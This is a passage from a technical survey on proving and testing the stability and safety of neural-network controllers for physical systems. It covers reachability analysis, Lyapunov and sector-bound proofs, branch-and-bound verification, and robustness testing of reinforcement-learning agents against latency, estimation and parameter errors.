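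Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop formed by a ReLU controller and a plant ever reaches a given set of bad states. This holds even when the plant's next state is whatever the controller commands, the controller has only three inputs and six hidden layers, and the loop starts from a single known state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the safety question is also undecidable with a nonlinear plant, whatever the controller.

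Real tasks end after a finite time, which makes the question decidable again. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) determined how hard the question is for a ReLU network four units wide whose output is fed back as its input. If the description of the problem grows in proportion to the number of steps, the question is NP-complete. If the description contains only the digits of that number, so that one more digit means ten times as many steps, the question provably has no polynomial-time method. The computation needed grows with the number of steps even though the network stays narrow.

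Their construction reads each new digit of the tape by multiplying a number by four, which enlarges the difference between two states. A loop that never enlarges such differences cannot do this, and Bournez and colleagues expect such loops to be easier to check, though they have not proved it. Most controllers are meant to shrink these differences. The tape would also have to be stored in the far decimal places of the state, where a real sensor delivers only noise. For a working controller, then, undecidability mainly rules out a universal checking program.

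### Bounds loosen with every step

Many practical tools approximate the answer by computing a set that is guaranteed to contain all possible outputs. This set can be quite tight for one evaluation of a network, but it begins to loosen when the tool feeds it back in for the next step.

Take the clipped network again, and let it update its command every tenth of a second. A simple approximation of the plant is then

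next x = 1.1x + 0.1u

Suppose x starts between 0.2 and 0.4, so the command u lies between −0.8 and −0.4. Then 1.1x lies between 0.22 and 0.44, and 0.1u lies between −0.08 and −0.04. Adding the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.40 for the next x. In the second step, which starts from that interval, u lies between −0.80 and −0.28, and the same calculation gives 0.074 to 0.412 for the following x.

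| Step | States that can occur | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.08 to 0.15 | −0.75 to 1.13 |

The true interval shrinks by a tenth at every step, while the calculated one at first grows by 30%. After nine steps the calculated interval extends past 1, where the network cannot recover, so the calculation can no longer rule out failure, even though the real system never fails. The bounds on the network's output are exact throughout. The error comes from treating x and u as independent, which allows the highest x to occur with the weakest correction, when here a higher x always brings a stronger correction.

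Shorter time steps do not help. Under the unclipped rule u = −2x, the calculated interval grows about fourteenfold in one second with steps of a tenth of a second, and about twentyfold with millisecond steps. Cortez and colleagues' agent issues 5,000 commands in a five-second episode, or one per millisecond.

Having several state variables causes a further loss of precision, known as the *wrapping effect*. If the plant rotates a square of states by 45°, an upright box around the result needs sides 1.41 times as long. The next rotation applies to that larger box, so after one full revolution the sides are 16 times as long as they should be, although the true set of states has only rotated. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), reports that early tools often had this problem when they simply chained a network analyser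 to a plant analyser.

Keeping u as a formula in x removes much of the error. In this example, the next state becomes 1.1x − 0.2x = 0.9x, and the interval is exact. For larger networks, Manganaris and colleagues describe tools that preserve most of this cancellation by replacing the network with a polynomial over the current set of states.

A different kind of argument needs no chain. We can divide the range from −0.5 to 0.5 into five pieces of width 0.2 and apply the crude interval calculation once to each. From the piece between 0.3 and 0.5, the next x is at most 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49. By symmetry, the next x from the lowest piece is at least −0.49, and from the middle three pieces it is well inside the range. No state in the range can leave it in one step, so these five calculations prove that none ever leaves it. Finding a range with this property is difficult, and it gets much harder as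 the number of state variables grows.

### Plants without usable equations

The proofs so far assumed a plant whose equation fits on one line. Engineers often train a policy on a simulator that looks up aerodynamic coefficients in tables, stops a robot's foot when it meets the floor, or switches between engine modes. Such a simulator computes one trajectory at a time, which is not enough for a proof that must cover all states at once. Manganaris and colleagues consider this a basic limit of methods that compute how sets of states evolve. Those methods need accurate, deterministic models in particular formats, and they have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

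These obstacles are not equally serious. A table with linear interpolation is a piecewise formula, much like a ReLU network, and a tool can bound it piece by piece. Modeling a contact takes one set of equations for the foot in the air, another for the foot on the ground, and a rule for switching between them. A proof can include both the table and the contact if someone writes them out.

Guarantees are harder to obtain for a closed simulator, whose code nobody can inspect. Simulations check only the starting states that were sampled, and behaviour can change sharply between them, as the spike in the earlier example shows. Covering the states in between requires a limit on how steeply the behaviour can change from one starting state to the next. For a network, this limit can be computed from the weights, though it is often very loose. For a closed simulator, it has to be estimated from samples.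 Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples the starting states densely and uses such an estimate to cover the rest, but the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

The policy's inputs can also make a proof harder. The count of 26 million regions depended on having four inputs. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056, enough that the first layer alone could produce all 2³⁶ of its combinations, about 69 billion. It is also unclear which images the proof should cover. A box around one image contains mostly pictures that no camera would take, and it may leave out the same scene in different light. If a policy reads past observations, they become part of the closed loop's state, so ten past measurements of the cart and pendulum add 40 numbers. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools accept only fairly small feedforward networks with piecewise-linear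 units, while leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has only begun.

This argument is the strongest of the four when the policy works from camera images in a complicated simulator, but it is weak for a small network that reads a few state variables of a plant with known equations.

### Proofs in other terms

Control theory has long analyzed nonlinear loops, mainly with *Lyapunov functions*, which do not require a transfer function. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. If such a function exists, the state has to approach the target.

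For the plant dx/dt = ax + u, with a anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, x² will do. Write the controller as u = −2x + n(x), where n(x) is whatever the network adds to the linear rule. Then x² changes at the rate

2(a − 2)x² + 2x·n(x)

The first term is at most −x², so the sum is negative whenever |n(x)| is less than half of |x|. This single inequality covers a range of plants and every network that satisfies it. The result also holds if a changes during the run, which the linear proofs for constant plants did not cover.

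For positive x, the clipped network has n(x) = 0 up to x = 0.5 and n(x) = 2x − 1 above that. The inequality holds up to x = 2/3, so every start between −2/3 and 2/3 returns to zero for every plant in the range. The interval cannot be larger, because with a = 1.5 the loop cannot recover from any start beyond 2/3. The network with the spike violates the same inequality at x = 0.51, where it got stuck, because the spike adds 0.28, which is more than half of 0.51.

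Talukder and Kumar (2021) apply this idea to plants with several states in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*. Their controller is a linear rule plus a network. They compute how steep the network can be before the proof fails, and a region of attraction that holds for every network below that limit. The network is in effect one more member of an uncertainty set, so the proof does not require knowing its individual weights.

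Verification is still hard with Lyapunov functions. For complicated control loops, the function is often a neural network too, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that checking whether a ReLU network's output decreases along every trajectory is co-NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every case. The paper does give an exact check, which works by enumeration.

The proofs also hold only under certain conditions. Talukder and Kumar assume that the plant's equations are smooth and that the target stays an equilibrium for every value of the uncertain parameters. A foot striking the floor violates the first assumption. A drone with an unknown load can violate the second. A heavier drone needs more thrust to hover, so a controller that computes thrust from the current state alone will settle below its intended height.

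## What can now be proved about neural controllers

The proof with x² was easy because the plant has one state variable and a reader can check the inequality by hand. For a larger loop, a computer has to find the Lyapunov function and check it for every state in a region and every plant in the uncertainty set. The methods differ mainly in how they describe the network. A tighter description makes it possible to prove more but slows the calculation.

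### Trapping each neuron between two lines

A neuron receives a number v and outputs w = φ(v), where φ is a fixed curve such as the ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, drop the exact curve and keep two lines through the origin that enclose it. If the lines have slopes α and β, then

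(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

This is a *sector bound*. For ReLU and tanh, slopes of 0 and 1 always work. The bound is useful because it is quadratic in v and w, as is the rate of change of a quadratic Lyapunov function, so a proof can add the two together.

Take the plant dx/dt = x + u with a one-neuron controller, u = −2·tanh(x). Then x² changes at the rate 2x² − 4xw, where w = tanh(x). The sector from 0 to 1 is too wide for a proof, because it also contains a neuron that always outputs zero, and with that neuron x runs away. But as long as x stays between −1 and 1, tanh(x) lies between the lines of slope 0.76 and 1. Adding four times this narrower sector product to the rate gives

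2x² − 4xw + 4(w − 0.76x)(x − w) = −4(w − 0.38x)² − 0.46x²

The right side is negative unless x and w are both zero. The product we added is never negative for this neuron, so the rate is also negative and x² falls. Therefore x stays inside the interval, and every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 returns to zero. The same argument works on wider intervals until the lower slope drops to one half, at x = 1.915. The real loop also stops recovering there, so in this example the sector bound proves recovery for every start that does recover.

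With several state variables, the Lyapunov function becomes xᵀPx for some matrix P, and each neuron contributes its own sector product, with its own multiplier in place of the 4. The sum is negative for all states and neuron outputs exactly when a certain matrix is negative definite. This condition is a *linear matrix inequality*, and semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimisation, finds P and the multipliers together. The user chooses an interval for the inputs of the first layer, and the program calculates the intervals and slopes for the later layers. A second inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the region where those intervals hold. Together, the two inequalities prove that the ellipsoid lies within the region of attraction.

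The method handles errors in the plant model the same way. An unknown component whose output w is at most 0.3 times its input v satisfies 0.09v² − w² ≥ 0, and this expression gets a multiplier too. For a component with memory, such as a delay, the inequality holds only for a running total over time and is called an *integral quadratic constraint*. Yin and colleagues used the method on an inverted pendulum and on the steering of a car with an uncertain actuator.

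#### Training inside the guarantee

Yin and colleagues analyse a finished network, whereas Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, enforce the guarantee during training. The designer chooses a disk margin, which is the allowance for simultaneous gain and phase errors. After each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm checks whether the updated controller still has a certificate for that margin. If not, it solves a semidefinite program to replace the controller with a nearby one that does, and training continues.

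The plant must be linear, except for components that quadratic constraints can describe. The unknown factor in the loop may be nonlinear or change with time, which the classical disk margin does not allow. The controller can have memory, so it can work without measuring every state variable. The simulator that supplies the reward can be more detailed than the model used in the proof. Junnarkar and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod.

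The proof uses the full sector from 0 to 1 for every neuron, so it also covers a controller whose neurons all output zero. In that case only the linear part remains, so it must stabilise the plant with the required margin on its own. Training can improve the reward only by adding to a linear controller that is already robust.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, criticise earlier designs for relying on this wide sector. They propose neurons that an algebraic equation describes exactly. For example, w = 4v/(v² + 4) resembles tanh for small v and satisfies w(v² + 4) = 4v, so the proof needs no enclosing lines. Their method finds stabilising controllers for nonlinear plants with noise and uncertain parameters.

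The ReLU also has an exact description: w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses this description for plants whose equations are polynomials. Its program proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, much as the one-neuron proof ended with two squares.

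They also show how a local proof can go wrong. Suppose that x doubles at every step, and let V = (x² − 4)²/5. For every nonzero x between −½ and ½, V falls from one step to the next, yet the loop is unstable. V falls because it has a peak at the target, x = 0, and the state is moving away from it. A valid proof also needs a set of the form V ≤ γ that has the target in its interior and lies within the region where V falls.

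#### Larger networks

In the basic method, the matrix grows with the number of neurons, so large networks soon exhaust the computer's memory. A method that needs much less computation describes the network only by its *Lipschitz constant*, the most by which it can amplify the difference between two inputs, and applies the small-gain theorem. This discards nearly all information about how the network and the plant interact.

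*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses fast Lipschitz estimates to condense the network while keeping part of its coupling to the plant. The size of the remaining matrix inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers and no longer on the network's depth. The plant is still linear, with added perturbations that can include a saturating actuator, delay effects and unmodelled dynamics.

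Their proof shows that two runs of the same loop converge toward each other. This approach is useful when the network's added constants shift the loop's fixed point by an unknown amount. But such convergence is a weaker property than ordinary stability, and Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the runs converge without settling at any fixed point.

### Cutting the region into boxes

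The five-interval proof in the previous section was a small example of *branch and bound*, done by hand. The program α,β-CROWN automates this method. It takes a formula f and a box of inputs, and computes a lower bound for f over the box. If the bound is positive, f is positive throughout the box. Otherwise, the program divides the problem into smaller cases and computes a tighter bound for each. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

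*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) applies α,β-CROWN to a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor at the pivot is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. The loop has four state variables: the pendulum's angle and speed, and two numbers the controller carries from one step to the next. The controller has eight ReLU units. The certificate V, which serves as the Lyapunov function, combines a quadratic with a second neural network. In one experiment this second network has 256 hidden units, making it far larger than the controller.

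Training starts from a controller and a quadratic V obtained from matrix inequalities. An optimiser searches for states, disturbances and model errors that violate the conditions on V, and the program adjusts V and the controller to remove the violations. When the search finds no violations for a set number of rounds, the program enlarges the region and continues. After training, α,β-CROWN looks for the largest set V ≤ ρ on which it can prove that the state never leaves the set and that V changes as the guarantee requires.

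The first experiment allowed a disturbance torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit and proved a bound on its effect. The second allowed the delivered torque to differ from the command by up to a quarter, which covers any gain from 0.75 to 1.25, whether fixed or varying. The table gives the certified area in the angle-speed plane, in rad²/s, and the total computing time.

| Method | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with gain error | Time |
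|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Branch and bound, before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Branch and bound, V trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Branch and bound, V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The first two rows use the same controller and the same quadratic V. Changing only the checker multiplied the certified area by 51 in the first experiment, and all the training that followed multiplied it by another 1.5. The matrix inequality had missed most of the region that could already be certified for the untrained controller. It bounds the neurons, the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's limit between straight lines, and the looseness of these bounds accumulates. The matrix inequality is faster to check, however. In the last run of the second experiment, verification took 96 of the 115 minutes.

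In the first experiment, α,β-CROWN proved the trained certificate on an area of 12.5. The search for counterexamples found no violations on an area of 13.1 but found some on larger areas, so the proof came within about 5% of the most that this V could certify. A different V might certify more, because a violation of the conditions on V does not mean that the pendulum falls.

The check leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the target, because α,β-CROWN proves only strict inequalities and both sides are zero at the target. A larger limitation is that the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of variables, and this loop has only four state variables.

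### Following sets of states forward

A reachability tool computes a set containing every state the loop can be in at each moment and checks that the set contains no unsafe states. The previous section showed how these sets grow when a tool treats the state and the command as independent. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) preserves the connection between them. In its simplest form, the paper's tool represents each state variable as a linear function of a few shared unknowns, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

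For the earlier example with x between 0.2 and 0.4, we can write x = 0.3 + 0.1z, with z anywhere between −1 and 1. The command −2x is then −0.6 − 0.2z, and the next state is

1.1(0.3 + 0.1z) + 0.1(−0.6 − 0.2z) = 0.27 + 0.09z

This gives the exact range, 0.18 to 0.36, whereas the plain interval calculation gave 0.14 to 0.40. For a real network, the tool finds two parallel linear bounds on the output, so the command keeps the same form. The tool then holds the command constant, moves the set through the plant's equations in small steps, and returns to the network when the next command is due.

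Long runs remain difficult to verify. On a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed set of reachable states typically had 1.9 times the volume of a set estimated by dense sampling. Over a run five times as long, the ratio was 18.6. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced these failures to 24% and the volume ratio for the longest run to 6.2.

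Shen and Chou also computed position ranges for a model of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps. The calculation took 0.2 seconds, and the ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling. The plant model can therefore be large. They say that long runs and plants with contacts remain difficult.

#### Repairing a controller that fails

Developers compare reachability tools on shared problems in the ARCH-COMP competition, which has a category for neural-network control systems. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a spacecraft-style docking task and the equations of a vehicle from that category, along with a cruise-control task. All three systems have few state variables, which the paper describes as usual for such benchmarks.

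ReachECO is a method for repairing a controller that fails verification. Retraining changes the whole policy and may introduce new faults. Blocking the last command before a collision is often too late, since a car may already be going too fast to stop. ReachECO works backwards from the failure. It searches for a safe alternative to the last command and, if there is none, goes back one step at a time until it finds a point from which the controller can still avoid the unsafe states. It then changes the controller at that point and repeats the verification.

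This works because their controllers, though trained by gradient descent, are an unusual kind of logic circuit that divides the state space into box-shaped cells and issues one fixed command in each. The tool can read the exact command for a cell without computing bounds on neuron outputs, and a repair changes only a list of cells. If the set of reachable states at some step lies inside the set from the step before, the proof holds for unlimited time.

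In the cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Given only the definition of a collision, it took about 19 seconds per controller and changed the command in roughly 13% of the cells. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Another method trained the controllers for another 200,000 steps in a way that took safety into account, but none of its five controllers avoided every collision even in simulation.

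In the vehicle task, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without an unsafe event, but verification failed because it found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. The simulated runs almost never reached some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the runs had missed a rare failure or the computed sets had been too large. A failed verification does not establish that a failure can occur unless someone also finds an actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe set.

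### Correcting the command at every step

A guarantee can also hold by construction, whatever the network computes. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a plant of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw

where w stands for everything unknown, including modelling errors, and its size has a known limit that may depend on x and u. A matrix inequality yields a robust linear controller and a Lyapunov function V for this whole set of plants. For each state x, there is then a set of *safe commands*, those that make V fall at a chosen rate even with the worst possible w. The set is never empty, because the linear controller's own command belongs to it. The network proposes a command, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest safe one.

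For the plant dx/dt = ax + u, with a anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, we can use V = x² and require it to fall at a rate of at least V. The worst case is a = 1.5, and the condition becomes

x·u ≤ −2x²

For positive x, the command must be −2x or lower. At x = 0.51, the network with the spike from the first section outputs −0.74, which is too weak. The final layer would change this to −1.02, and the state would return to zero, even if no one had found the spike.

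The layer is differentiable, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network through it, and the guarantee holds during training too. When the limit on w does not depend on the command, the correction needs only one ReLU. Donti and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with ordinary disturbances and with disturbances chosen by an optimiser to do the most harm. Each cell in the table gives the average loss in ordinary conditions, followed by the loss under the optimiser's disturbances. Lower is better. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

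| Task | PPO alone | Robust linear controller | PPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear system | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Cart and pendulum | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42 | 8.4 / 16 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 65 | 8.3 / 27 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.9 |

In ordinary conditions, the corrected policies performed nearly as well as the unrestricted ones and always beat the robust linear controller. Under the worst disturbances they also stayed stable, but their losses on the random system and the microgrid were far higher than the linear controller's. The guarantee covers only stability and how fast V falls, so a policy can satisfy it and still use a lot of control effort or take a path with high loss.

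The choice of V limits how well the method can perform, because the method forbids any command that makes V rise, even briefly on the way to the target. For the cart and pendulum and the quadrotor, w must also cover the error from linearising the plant, so the guarantee holds only when the system starts within a limited region. Donti and colleagues call their test systems simple by the standards of modern reinforcement learning.

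Later methods make the correction during or after training. Junnarkar and colleagues' training method for disk margins projects the weights after each update, so the finished controller needs no extra layer when it runs. ReachECO corrects a list of cells once, after training.

### Which errors the proofs cover

Wrong parameters are the easiest of the three errors to include. In a matrix inequality, they form one more block of bounded size. In branch and bound, an uncertain constant adds a dimension to the box, and in a reachability calculation it can join the state as a variable that never changes. Donti and colleagues include parameter error in w. Each of these additions makes the calculation slower or its result more conservative. A proof for the nominal equations alone, like those for the repaired cruise controllers, does not cover a car with weaker brakes.

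Estimation error is harder to cover because it can affect every command. Shen and Chou allow for an error in the estimated state at the start of a run, but in their closed-loop calculation the controller uses the true state from then on. The correction layer also needs the true state. Suppose a = 1.5 and the sensor on the one-line plant always reads 0.25 too low. The command −2(x − 0.25) is safe for the reported state, but x settles at 1 instead of 0. Wang and colleagues' model includes a disturbance at the network's input, so their bound can cover sensor noise. The bound limits how far the noise can push the system but does not guarantee a return to the target.

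Latency is the error that these proofs most often leave out. A neural controller's disk margin cannot be converted into a permitted delay in seconds, because the conversion for linear loops uses the crossover frequency, which a neural loop does not have. The disk cannot contain a delay directly either, at least for an unstable plant. Any delay inverts waves of some frequency, which is the same as multiplying them by −1. A disk that contains both 1 and −1 also contains 0, which no controller can tolerate on an unstable plant because it represents a dead motor.

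The gain test on the pendulum excludes delays for a different reason. It assumes that the error is at most a quarter of the current command at every instant, so the error must be zero whenever the command passes through zero. A delayed motor would still be delivering the previous command at that moment. The correction layer may also reduce the tolerance for delay. On the one-line plant it sets only a minimum strength, so it would allow u = −10x, which on the nominal plant has a quarter of the delay margin of u = −2x.

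Stability can also be proved for neural controllers that receive measurements at irregular times, with the motor holding the old command in between. Under u = −2x, holding the command for T seconds multiplies x by 2 − e^T, so the state shrinks as long as T is below 1.1 seconds. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) certifies such controllers under two schemes. In one, the sensor transmits the state only when the state has moved far enough from the last transmitted value. In the other, the loop computes in advance when the next transmission is due. The method computes the transmission rule together with an ellipsoid of starting states that return to the target, and it assumes that the sensors measure every state variable.

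Engineers can account for delays in general with integral quadratic constraints, which Yin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all use to describe errors in the plant. Proofs that use these constraints belong to the same family as the matrix inequality that certified a region of 0.16 for the pendulum controller, compared with 8.2 for branch and bound on the same controller. An engineer who needs a proof that covers delays may therefore have to accept a much smaller certified region. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend their branch-and-bound method to these constraints in future work.

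## How a nominal agent is tested in non-nominal environments

Most trained controllers have no proof of robustness, so engineers test them in simulation with deliberately added errors. They freeze the policy's weights, choose the errors, their ranges and how each one behaves over time, and run the closed loop many times. They then score the runs against stated requirements and compare them with a second controller's runs. The results depend heavily on these choices.

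### Freezing the policy and choosing the errors

A frozen policy no longer learns, and engineers usually also switch off the random draws used in training, so a given input always produces the same command. The test then covers only one set of weights, so it matters how they were chosen. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, trained controllers under 240 combinations of algorithm, network size and inputs, and saved each network 30 times during training. Only nine of about 5,000 controllers met their requirements. The same training method would usually produce a worse controller than those nine, so a test of one of them doesn't show how well the method typically performs.

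If engineers choose a controller's weights using the same conditions they later test it on, luck in the selection raises the test score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) selected saved controllers by their worst score on 30 conditions, then tested the selected ones on a larger set of 100.

An error can enter through the measurements, the commands or the plant. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, can introduce errors in each of these separately or in combination. It can also corrupt the reward, which affects training but not the commands of a frozen policy.

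Changing only the range of an error can change a test's result. Under *u* = −2*x*, the plant d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u* returns to zero whenever *a* is below 2. If a test samples *a* uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, the controller passes every run. If the range extends to 2.5, it passes 75% of them. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), another benchmark, warns that the choice of disturbance settings can significantly change how algorithms compare. One of its examples samples gravity between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², which covers increases in the robot's weight up to about double but no decreases.

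Whether a test condition is new to a policy also depends on what varied during its training. Fabisch and colleagues first trained policies on the nominal model of their spacecraft, always starting from the same attitude. These policies beat the conventional controller on that model but did worse than it when either the starting angles or the inertia changed. With slow flap actuators, the learned policies did better than the conventional controller, whose performance dropped sharply once the actuators had less than about half their nominal speed of response. Testing only one of these errors would have given a misleading overall ranking. Bernini and colleagues, by contrast, drew their starting states from wide ranges, and they credit this for much of the robustness they later found in their nominal networks.

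### How an error behaves over time

An engineer can draw an error once and hold it for the whole episode, or redraw it at every step. The two tests can give different results even when the error has the same range. Suppose a is drawn uniformly from 1 to 2.6 and the controller is again u = −2x. With one draw per episode, x grows without bound whenever a exceeds 2, which happens in 37.5% of episodes. With a new draw every hundredth of a second, the loop responds mainly to the average, 1.8, and x shrinks to about 14% of its starting value in ten seconds in practically every run.

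An error in the mass lasts the whole flight, so the realistic test is to sample the mass once and keep it fixed during the run. Varying a parameter within a run can also be a harsher test than keeping it fixed. In the earlier spring example, the swing grows only if the stiffness changes in step with the motion.

The duration of a disturbance matters as much as its size. If we add a push d to the command of the nominal one-line plant, the loop becomes dx/dt = −x + d. A constant push of 0.5 moves x to 0.5 and holds it there. A random push with a standard deviation of 0.5, redrawn every 0.02 seconds, typically moves x by 0.05, because successive pushes mostly cancel. A single push of 0.5 that lasts 0.04 seconds moves x by 0.02.

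Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found similar differences when testing four learning algorithms on a simulated cart and pendulum. All four handled random noise on the commands fairly well, but a constant push did far more harm, even at smaller sizes. PPO, the best of the four, kept its score up to a push of about 5 newtons. The policies could handle much larger pushes when these lasted only two control steps, and the tests went up to 110 newtons. A measurement error lasting two steps had no visible effect even when it was very large, but a repeating sawtooth error soon made every policy struggle to keep the pendulum up.

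Randomly drawn model errors also seldom include the most harmful combination. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares random model errors with errors chosen by an opponent trained to do damage. Over 1,000 simulated flights per case, switching from random errors to the opponent's raised the learned controller's average path error from 2.29 to 2.77 metres and the conventional controller's from 4.98 to 5.96 metres. Both increases are about 20%, although only the learned controller had trained against such an opponent.

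### Scoring the runs

The easiest score to interpret is the share of runs that meet a written requirement. Many studies instead report an average reward, which can hide failures. For example, Glossop's score is averaged over the steps completed, and a run ends early if the controller fails. Under large constant pushes, the algorithm SAC scored slightly higher than the controllers it was compared with, which Glossop attributed to SAC failing sooner.

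Some studies score each controller relative to its own undisturbed run. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), drones use a camera to follow a target. Noise in the images cut the reward of two learned policies by 25% and 27%, and that of two classical controllers by 37% and 39%. But the learned policies tracked less accurately than the classical controllers even without the noise. For example, a controller that fell from 60 points to 45 would lose a smaller share than one that fell from 100 to 63, but would still score lower. The study's survival rates are easier to compare, and they stayed above 97% for the learned policies but fell to between 85% and 87% for the classical ones.

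The best controller can also depend on the requirements. In one test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a linear controller tracked best under noise and disturbances, while a network trained with the TD3 algorithm used less than a third of its control effort. Fabisch and colleagues later trained policies on varied models. These policies completed 98 to 100 of 100 test flights, against 79 for the conventional controller, so they would suit an engineer who cares most about not losing the vehicle. An engineer who cares more about precision might choose the conventional controller, because its median error in the most important angle was 0.05°, about half that of the learned policies.

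### One agent and three kinds of error

Cortez and colleagues started from their best nominal agent, which met all five requirements of its flight-control task on the reference model. The requirements limited tracking error, overshoot, command size and command noise, which was measured in two ways.

Cortez and colleagues then continued training the nominal agent with errors added, separately for each kind of error. The program drew a new random error before each episode and held it constant until the episode ended. They tried four upper limits for each kind of error and dropped every run that had diverged by episode 2,500. This left one limit for each kind, and they continued those three runs to 5,000 episodes. They then compared each retrained agent with the nominal agent over a much wider range of errors.

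| | Latency | Estimation error | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits tried in retraining | 1, 3, 5, 10 ms | 1, 2, 3, 5% | 5, 7, 10, 15% |
| Limit that converged | 5 ms | 3% | 5% |
| Range of the tests | 0 to 40 ms | −10% to 10% | −40% to 40% |
| *How often the retrained agent improved on the nominal one:* | | | |
| Tracking error | 0% | 60% | 62% |
| Overshoot | 25% | 66% | 83% |
| Size of command | 0% | 92% | 98% |
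| Command noise, first measure | 7.5% | 78% | 100% |
| Command noise, second measure | 5% | 82% | 99% |

Cortez and colleagues call the percentages success rates "in improving the robustness" of the nominal agent. Each one is the share of test conditions in which the retrained agent did better on that requirement. (The latency figures are all whole fortieths, which fits one test for each millisecond up to 40.)

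These rates compare two agents and do not give the share of conditions in which either one met its requirements. Suppose the limit on tracking error is 1. If retraining reduces the error from 3 to 2 in every condition, the success rate is 100% even though both agents always fail. If retraining increases the error from 0.2 to 0.3 in every condition, the success rate is 0% even though both agents always pass. The 0% for latency means that retraining never improved tracking, but it does not show how much latency the nominal agent could tolerate.

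Cortez and colleagues conclude that retraining succeeded for estimation errors and parameter errors but failed for latency. Retraining with latency also made the agent worse on the reference model, with poorer tracking and a less steady command. Retraining with estimation errors improved the agent there, with less overshoot and a smoother command. Retraining with parameter errors made the command smoother but the tracking worse.

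The improvement on the reference model suggests that the nominal agent had not finished learning. Some of its gains under estimation error may therefore come from the additional 5,000 episodes rather than from the errors in them. Training a copy for equally long without added errors would have separated the two effects.

Most of the test conditions also lay outside the range used in retraining. The latency agent had trained with at most 5 ms of latency, so 35 of the 40 tested latencies were new to it. For parameter errors, retraining covered only an eighth of the tested range. A single percentage for the whole range can hide the fact that an agent improves on small errors and gets worse on large ones, or the reverse.

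Cortez and colleagues describe estimation and parameter errors as following a normal distribution, with the limit at three standard deviations, but for retraining they drew the errors evenly across the range. The agents therefore trained on large errors far more often than the assumed distribution would produce them. An even draw falls in the outer third of the range one time in three, compared with less than one time in twenty for a draw from the normal distribution.

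Chance in training is a bigger problem. Retraining with up to 5 ms of latency converged, although the milder limits of 1 and 3 ms diverged. Similarly, retraining converged with 3% estimation error but not with 1% or 2%. If difficulty alone determined the outcome, the milder settings should have converged too. Cortez and colleagues also repeated the nominal training nine times. None of the resulting agents met all the requirements, and two tracked very poorly. Each column of the table describes a single retrained agent, so retraining again with the same settings could have given quite different percentages.

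The tests also applied only one kind of error at a time, whereas a real vehicle has all three at once. The loop u = −2x stays stable with either a doubled gain or a delay of 0.4 seconds, but not both, and a neural controller could behave the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that robustness to one kind of error need not carry over to other kinds or to combinations.

### A quadcopter with a weakened motor

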